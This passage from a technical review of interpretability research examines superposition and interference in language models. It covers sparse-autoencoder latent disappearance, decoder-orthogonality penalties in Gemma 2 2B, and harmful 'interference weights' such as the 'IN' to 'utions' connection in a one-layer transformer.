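In an appendix, Bolik and colleagues tested interference more directly. They took the activation at a bare noun and added a random combination of up to 2,000 decoder vectors from the same SAE, scaled to the activation's length. They counted how many of the original latents disappeared. In separate versions, the coefficients were all positive, of mixed sign, or all negative.

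In the Gemma models, positive combinations removed about as many latents as real adjectives did in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, while the other two versions generally removed few. In later layers, real adjectives removed more. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three versions removed many latents. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference is a plausible contributor but not a sufficient explanation.

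That seems fair, though the test is weak evidence either way. One adjective is unlikely to add a disturbance as long as the whole activation, or to involve hundreds of random latents. The positive combinations may also be much less varied than they look. If the decoder vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.0026, as in Nanda's dictionary, the average decoder direction accounts for about 75% of the squared length of a positive combination of 1,500 vectors. Mixed signs cancel this shared component. The difference between the versions in Gemma may reflect sensitivity to that one direction rather than crosstalk from many separate features.

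A more informative version would use the latents that each adjective activates, at their observed strengths. One could then use the overlaps to predict how far the reading of each "shovel" latent should fall, and check whether the latents with the largest predicted falls are the ones that disappear.

Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known, nearly orthogonal features. When the SAEs were wide enough, two features together activated mostly the same latents as they did separately. But the test inputs contained only one or two active features. In the largest version, with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical crosstalk from two features with random directions would be about 0.04. The training inputs had about 1,000 active features each, so the test didn't cover the conditions under which crosstalk would be strong.

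For now, the disappearance of latents is best treated as a property of the SAE encoder. The adjectives change the model's activation at the noun, but whether a latent counts as active depends on the SAE's encoder vectors and thresholds, which the model doesn't use. Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether the model becomes less able to read "shovel" from the activation. A separate probe for the noun could help. If its score stayed the same while the latents disappeared, the activation would still contain the information, and the SAE would have failed to detect it.

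### Swapping features in a model with a more orthogonal SAE

Another approach is to reduce the overlaps and see whether interventions on one feature have fewer side effects. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B. They started with a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and trained it further on mathematics problems, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between decoder vectors. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 so everything the later layers received had passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They made four versions, with penalty weights of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and all four solved test problems about equally well.

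Their theory considers an idealised model that reads each feature along its own direction. After an intervention of size $\delta$ on one feature, the average squared error in the output is at most

$$C\,S\,(k\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $k$ is the number of active features, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their strengths, and $C$ depends on how strongly the features affect the output. $S$ is the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over features. For 65,536 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, $S$ is about 28.4, and the Welch bound is 27.4, so a better arrangement could improve this guarantee by only about 4%. Larger gains would have to come from removing overlap beyond the random level, or from using fewer latents.

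The main experiment swapped first names. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male names and chose 30 word problems about men. Wherever the original name's latent was active, they turned it off and activated another name's latent at a strength of 200. Testing every combination of problem, original name and new name gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the model's solution 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, with no significant change in mathematical accuracy.

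Solutions with and without the swap were compared to look for side effects. Overlap recall is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap. Divergence measures how much the mix of active latents changes. Fewer side effects should mean higher recall and lower divergence.

| Measure | No penalty | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, names | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
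| Recall, animals | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Recall, locations | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
| Divergence, names | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Divergence, animals | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Divergence, locations | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

Only recall for animals improves at every step. For locations, recall shows no clear trend, although divergence is much lower with the strongest penalty. For names, the two weaker penalties make both measures worse. Miller and colleagues describe a significant gain in recall for locations, but their detailed results show it for animals instead. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test cases, and the paper describes only one training run per penalty. Some of the differences could therefore be due to chance variation between runs, and the uneven results for names make this more likely.

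The better name swaps are harder to dismiss, because the success rate rose with each increase in the penalty. The same happened in a smaller repeat with Llama 3.2 1B, where stronger penalties also removed the old name more reliably. But less overlap may not be the only reason the swaps improved. In Gemma, the model with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many latents as the one without a penalty. For random directions, using fewer latents would by itself reduce $S$ among the latents in use by about a third, far more than rearranging the vectors could.

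The experiment also doesn't show how much interference the original Gemma 2 2B had. All four versions, including the one without a penalty, have an SAE inserted in the middle of the model, and their later layers have adapted to it. If the penalty does reduce side effects, this shows that overlap matters in a model forced to work through the SAE's decoder vectors. The original model's features may have had different directions, and its later layers may have read them in ways that avoided the crosstalk.

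### A test that would count

A convincing test on a language model could start with a neuron, because its input weights are a reading vector that the model itself uses. Researchers would choose a neuron that reliably detects something easy to check, such as Arabic script, and collect texts without any Arabic script. They would estimate the directions and strengths of the other features from separate texts, then use the overlaps between those directions and the neuron's input weights to predict its input on the texts without Arabic. The predictions should match the measured inputs in size, leave only a small remainder, and be much more accurate than predictions from shuffled overlaps.

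The next step would be to edit the texts. Suppose a text is about law and sport, both at strength 1, and these features overlap with the neuron's input weights by 0.3 and 0.1. The false reading should be 0.4. Removing the legal content should lower it to 0.1, after allowing for anything the edit adds. If it stays at 0.4, the neuron is probably responding to a feature missing from the list, or its label is wrong. Subtracting the law direction from the activation wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because arithmetic guarantees that the reading falls by 0.3.

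This would show that crosstalk exists, but not that it is harmful. To test that, researchers could subtract the predicted crosstalk from only the neuron's input and see whether the model's predictions improve.

Prieto and colleagues could separate signal from interference exactly in their Wikipedia autoencoder, because its features were words from a known list. Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a large language model, for which no such list exists.

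## Interference in the weights of a trained transformer

Interference is easier to observe in a model's weights than in its activations. Weights don't change with the text, and the full list of a model's input and output tokens is already known. The best evidence comes from a one-layer transformer small enough for researchers to test its connections one at a time. They found that some of its large connections only ever make its predictions worse.

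### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on another through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for pairs of layers, multiplying the matrix that one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix that a later layer uses to read from it. For two single components, if one adds the representation vector $d$ to the stream and the other reads the stream with the reading vector $e$, the virtual weight between them is the overlap of the two vectors, the inner product $e \cdot d$.

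Every component that writes to the residual stream has a virtual weight to every component that later reads from it, even if the two are unrelated. A model can't set all these weights independently. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256 has 16.8 million direct virtual weights from input tokens to output tokens, but they all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries. Changing one entry in an input token's vector changes that token's weights to nearly all 4,096 outputs, so improving one weight can make others worse.

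In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), which contains the one-layer analysis, Turner, Wu and Batson define interference weights as virtual weights between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An alternative definition treats interference as the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the model had enough dimensions. If that value is 1 and the actual weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, the whole weight of 0.7 is useful if removing it increases the loss.

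### Earlier signs of interference weights

The first signs of this interference came from two one-layer transformers trained on the same data from different random starts. An SAE trained on each model had a latent for Arabic script, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Researchers then compared the weights that give each latent's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens used to write Arabic formed a separate cluster with high weights in both models. The weights to most other tokens were centred on zero and had little correlation between the models.

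A useful connection should appear in both models, while an accidental overlap should depend on how each model happened to arrange its directions. The uncorrelated weights in the scatter plot are therefore consistent with interference, but errors in the two SAEs could also produce them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced this pattern in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using a network whose correct weights are known. They reinterpreted the toy model of superposition as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. Ideally, $W^TW$ would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the off-diagonal entries of −½ are the interference weights.

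Olah and colleagues first trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They tested whether a weight was useful by setting it to zero and measuring the change in loss. They then trained a second network from another random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With more training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still differed between networks. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

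When a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions was trained on a more complicated circuit, in which outputs could depend on several inputs, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. In another experiment, the features were split into two groups, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative, like those between features that never occurred together in the original toy models.

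Large language models also have strong virtual weights between latents that aren't active together. In an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, a significant share of even the largest positive virtual weights (those above the 99.9999th percentile) connected latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Turner and colleagues describe this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the detailed analysis seems to cover only the 18-layer model. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the connections might matter on rarer text.

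### Expanding a one-layer transformer

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no biases. It also has no normalisation steps, which would rescale the residual stream by a different amount for each text. Each linear route through the model is therefore a fixed product of matrices.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. Their transcoder has 4,096 latents. They add its error back at every token, so the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

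They then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. Most connections start at one of the 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output, direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to latent, direct | 21.0 million |
| Latent to output | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to output, through one of four attention heads | 83.9 million |
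| Token or position to latent, through one of four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where a head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, or more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the list of changes that the weight makes to the scores of all output tokens, and let $p$ be the model's output probabilities. Then

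$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss.

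For a weight $w$ that leads straight to output token $j$, only one entry of $a$ is nonzero, and the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the source. For an input token, it is 1 when that token is the current input and 0 otherwise. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or its target is very unlikely.

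Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. For weights that lead straight to an output token, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

where $t$ is the actual next token and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 when that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $w$ is positive. Removing it lowers the probability of token $j$, which reduces the loss slightly whenever $j$ is wrong and increases it whenever $j$ is right. A weight can therefore help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a great deal of text to determine its average effect. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness and about a billion to estimate the helpfulness of randomly sampled weights.

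The table applies both formulas to two invented weights from the same input token.

| | Weight to token A | Weight to token B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted probability of the target | 0.001% | 20% |
| How often the target comes next | never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness, per use | 0.00001 | 0.020 |
| Helpfulness, per use | −0.000008 | +0.018 |

The weight to A is three times as large but almost 1,800 times less effective. It is also harmful, although only slightly.

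For small weights, the helpfulness formula is approximately

$$\text{helpfulness} \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \text{effectiveness}$$

where $L$ is the average loss. If training could adjust this weight without changing any others, it would stop at the value where the derivative is zero. Helpfulness would then be about equal to effectiveness, which is never negative. (For B, where the predicted and actual frequencies match, the two scores are indeed close.) A clearly harmful weight to an output token must therefore exist either because training hasn't finished adjusting it or because adjusting it would make other weights worse. The second explanation is what superposition would predict.

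### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The training text contains some academic titles in capital letters, including one with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". When the model has processed "ACETYLCHOLIN", its current token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". Three routes contribute to the score of each possible next token. The direct route from the current token and its position gives the highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". "E" still does well overall because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

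The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token is to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the direct route depends only on the current token, so it can only adjust how likely each token is to follow that one. It can't, for instance, restrict the "utions" weight to contexts where "utions" would be right. Whenever this weight affects the training loss, it increases the loss.

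The harm is very small. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other routes keep the probability of "utions" low. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capital letters.

This weight is hard to explain without some kind of interference. If it were a separate parameter, every training step on "IN" would lower it, because "utions" is always the wrong answer. Either the weight was large at random initialization and training never removed it, or it grew because training changed the vectors for "IN" and "utions" to improve other connections. Training a version in which each token-to-output weight is a separate parameter would help confirm this, but Turner and colleagues don't report such a test.

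They also don't identify the other connections responsible. Unrelated tokens might overlap because the model has too few dimensions to separate them. Alternatively, "IN" might share a direction with other word fragments that do take endings like "utions", which would make the harmful weight an exception to a useful rule. The weight counts as interference in both cases, but only the first involves the accidental overlap that people usually associate with superposition.

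### Why size doesn't identify interference

The largest virtual weights are sometimes the useful ones. For example, one latent in the transcoder responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the Chinese full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters, which are helpful. Its largest negative weights are to tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as "European", which also makes sense.

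Weight size is a much poorer guide to effectiveness for a latent that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the more effective ones.

Among the direct weights from "IN", size is only weakly related to effectiveness. The sizes vary relatively little, with a median about a third of the maximum. But effectiveness varies by about ten orders of magnitude, and its median is a ten-thousandth of its maximum. Since every weight has the same source, most of the variation in effectiveness must come from how probable the target token is when "IN" is present.

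Training also puts little pressure on a large weight to shrink when its target token is improbable. If the target never comes next, this pressure is proportional to the probability that the model gives it. Token A in the invented example has a probability of 0.001%, so the pressure is 20,000 times weaker than it would be at 20%. Once other routes have made a token very improbable, a large harmful weight to it can persist almost indefinitely. So the largest interference weights may be among the least important.

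These weights could still matter on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. If such an input weakened the routes that normally keep "utions" improbable, the weight from "IN", which has little effect on ordinary text, could have a much larger one.

### Inhibition of a newline latent

Another latent responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java. However, its direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and its strongest negative ones come from other whitespace tokens, such as runs of spaces.

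The positions are unimportant because each also affects the latent through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues measured both effects across 271 texts and found that when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99 on average. The sum of the two effects never exceeded about 30% of the amount required to activate the latent.

The main signal comes from earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public", which reach the latent through attention. This signal is about equally strong at line breaks and at other whitespace, so it can't distinguish them. The direct weights make the distinction. If $\theta$ is the latent's threshold and $w_t$ is the direct weight of the current token $t$, then, leaving out the small position effect, the latent is active when

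$$\text{input from attention} > \theta - w_t$$

For example, let $\theta$ be 1, with $w_t = 0.1$ for a line break and $w_t = -2$ for a run of spaces. The latent then activates at a line break when the attention input is above 0.9, and at a run of spaces when it is above 3. An attention input of 1.5 activates the latent only at line breaks. The strong negative weights are therefore useful, and they rank near the top on both the effectiveness and helpfulness scores.

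To calculate a weight's effectiveness, Turner and colleagues recompute its target latent's activity without the weight. This captures the effect of negative weights that keep the latent inactive. A simpler version that counted a weight only when its target latent is active would miss them. In the example, removing the −2 would raise the input at a run of spaces from −0.5 to 1.5, which would wrongly activate the latent. Across the whole model, negative weights account for about 30% of the total effectiveness.

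This way of setting a threshold resembles the token-specific inhibition in *JoMA*. However, the transcoder's latents have both biases and thresholds, while the original transformer has no biases. The example explains how the transcoder separates line breaks from other whitespace, and the MLP neurons it replaces may do so differently.

### How many weights matter

Most of the 331 million virtual weights have very little effect. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Before any removal, the loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens. The last column of the table shows each increase in loss divided by this improvement of 4.94 nats.

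| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Share of the model's improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first worked far worse than removing the least effective ones first, at every level of removal. But removing 99% of the virtual weights badly damaged the model even when the most effective ones stayed, and left about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters.

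The evidence for superposition comes from weights that are large or harmful, especially if they would have been small or helpful as separate parameters. The number of removable weights doesn't measure superposition. Most pairs of tokens rarely or never occur in sequence, so many of their weights would be irrelevant even in a model with plenty of dimensions.

Turner and colleagues tested 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness to see how helpfulness varies with it. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Some relationship is inevitable, because a weight has to change the predictions before it can help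 or hurt, but that doesn't explain why the strongest effects are nearly all helpful.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 47.6% had a positive average estimated helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their signs to be reliable, so 47.6% is a poor estimate of how many weights are useful. The total size of the effects is more informative. The positive values total about 13 times the negative ones, so harmful weights are common but do relatively little damage.

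Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.4% of the 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing interference therefore doesn't by itself make the model simple enough to read like a program.

These numbers depend on removing one weight at a time. Suppose one connection always adds 5 to a latent's input and another always subtracts 5, like the two effects of position on the newline latent. Removing either alone could seriously damage the predictions, so both would count as helpful, even though removing both would change nothing. The count of helpful weights may therefore include some whose only use is to cancel others.

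The count also depends on how one describes the model. If 1,000 tokens end words and 1,500 begin them, describing the tendency for a new word to follow the end of another would take 1.5 million token-to-token weights, but only one connection between a feature for "a word has ended" and another for "a word begins". Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would make the model much simpler, and that better ways of scoring the existing weights would help less.

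### Training time, model size and the transcoder

The transformer was trained on only about 98 million tokens, or 34 per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. More training might therefore remove some of the harmful weights, but probably not all of them, since interference weights remained in Olah and colleagues' toy networks after longer training.

This model has 16 tokens per dimension, which isn't unusual. GPT-2 small has about 65 and LLaMA-2-7B has 8. But this model has only one layer, so it is a poor guide to how interference builds up or gets corrected. In a deeper model, a false signal can pass through many MLP layers, each of which might reduce or amplify it. Most language models also have normalisation steps, so a virtual weight's effect depends on the text.

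The scores also depend slightly on the choice of zero point. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes all of a token's direct weights by the same amount and leaves the predictions unchanged. But it changes the effect of setting one of those weights to zero, and so changes the weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. The "utions" result holds for any zero point because the weight from "IN" to "utions" is always the largest of its group, so it always raises "utions" relative to every other token.

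The transcoder causes a more serious problem. A latent's output vector might mistakenly include a component that points towards Arabic tokens. The error term would cancel that component, but the virtual weights to those tokens would still look harmful, even though the original transformer has no such connection. Turner and colleagues didn't score the error term, and they acknowledge that several latents respond to more than one thing, so the results for the French and newline latents are less certain than those for "IN".

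The direct weights from input tokens to output tokens avoid this problem, because whether a text contains "IN" and whether "utions" comes next don't depend on a learned dictionary. The virtual weight is the inner product of two vectors that the transformer uses, one to represent the input token and one to compute the output token's score. Even if the weight is irrelevant or harmful, it can't be an error in estimating the model's features. The "utions" weight is therefore direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, though a very small one.

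### Estimating useful connections in larger models

Testing every virtual weight by removing it is too expensive in a large model, which can have millions of latents and trillions of connections. Researchers at Anthropic instead adjust each virtual weight according to how often its two latents are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities, the adjusted weight is

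$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

This is zero for latents that never occur together, however large $V_{ij}$ is. It removes many confusing connections, but it would also remove a negative weight that always keeps its target inactive. For example, it would remove the weights from whitespace to the newline latent if they suppressed that latent every time.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether the adjusted weights help predict what a latent does. In one example, two latents both responded to the word "green" and raised the scores of similar tokens. The first had strong adjusted weights to latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and the second had strong adjusted weights to latents for naming colours. When the researchers asked a language model what colour grass is, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red",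 while suppressing the first did not change it. When they asked for the numerical code for green, suppressing the first changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the correct latent always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activated each latent, and 0.381 when it also saw the latents with the strongest adjusted connections.

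The adjusted weights therefore seem to contain some useful information, although ten groups is a very small test. The experiment didn't include a condition with unadjusted virtual weights, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from filtering out interference or just from seeing any of the latents' connections.
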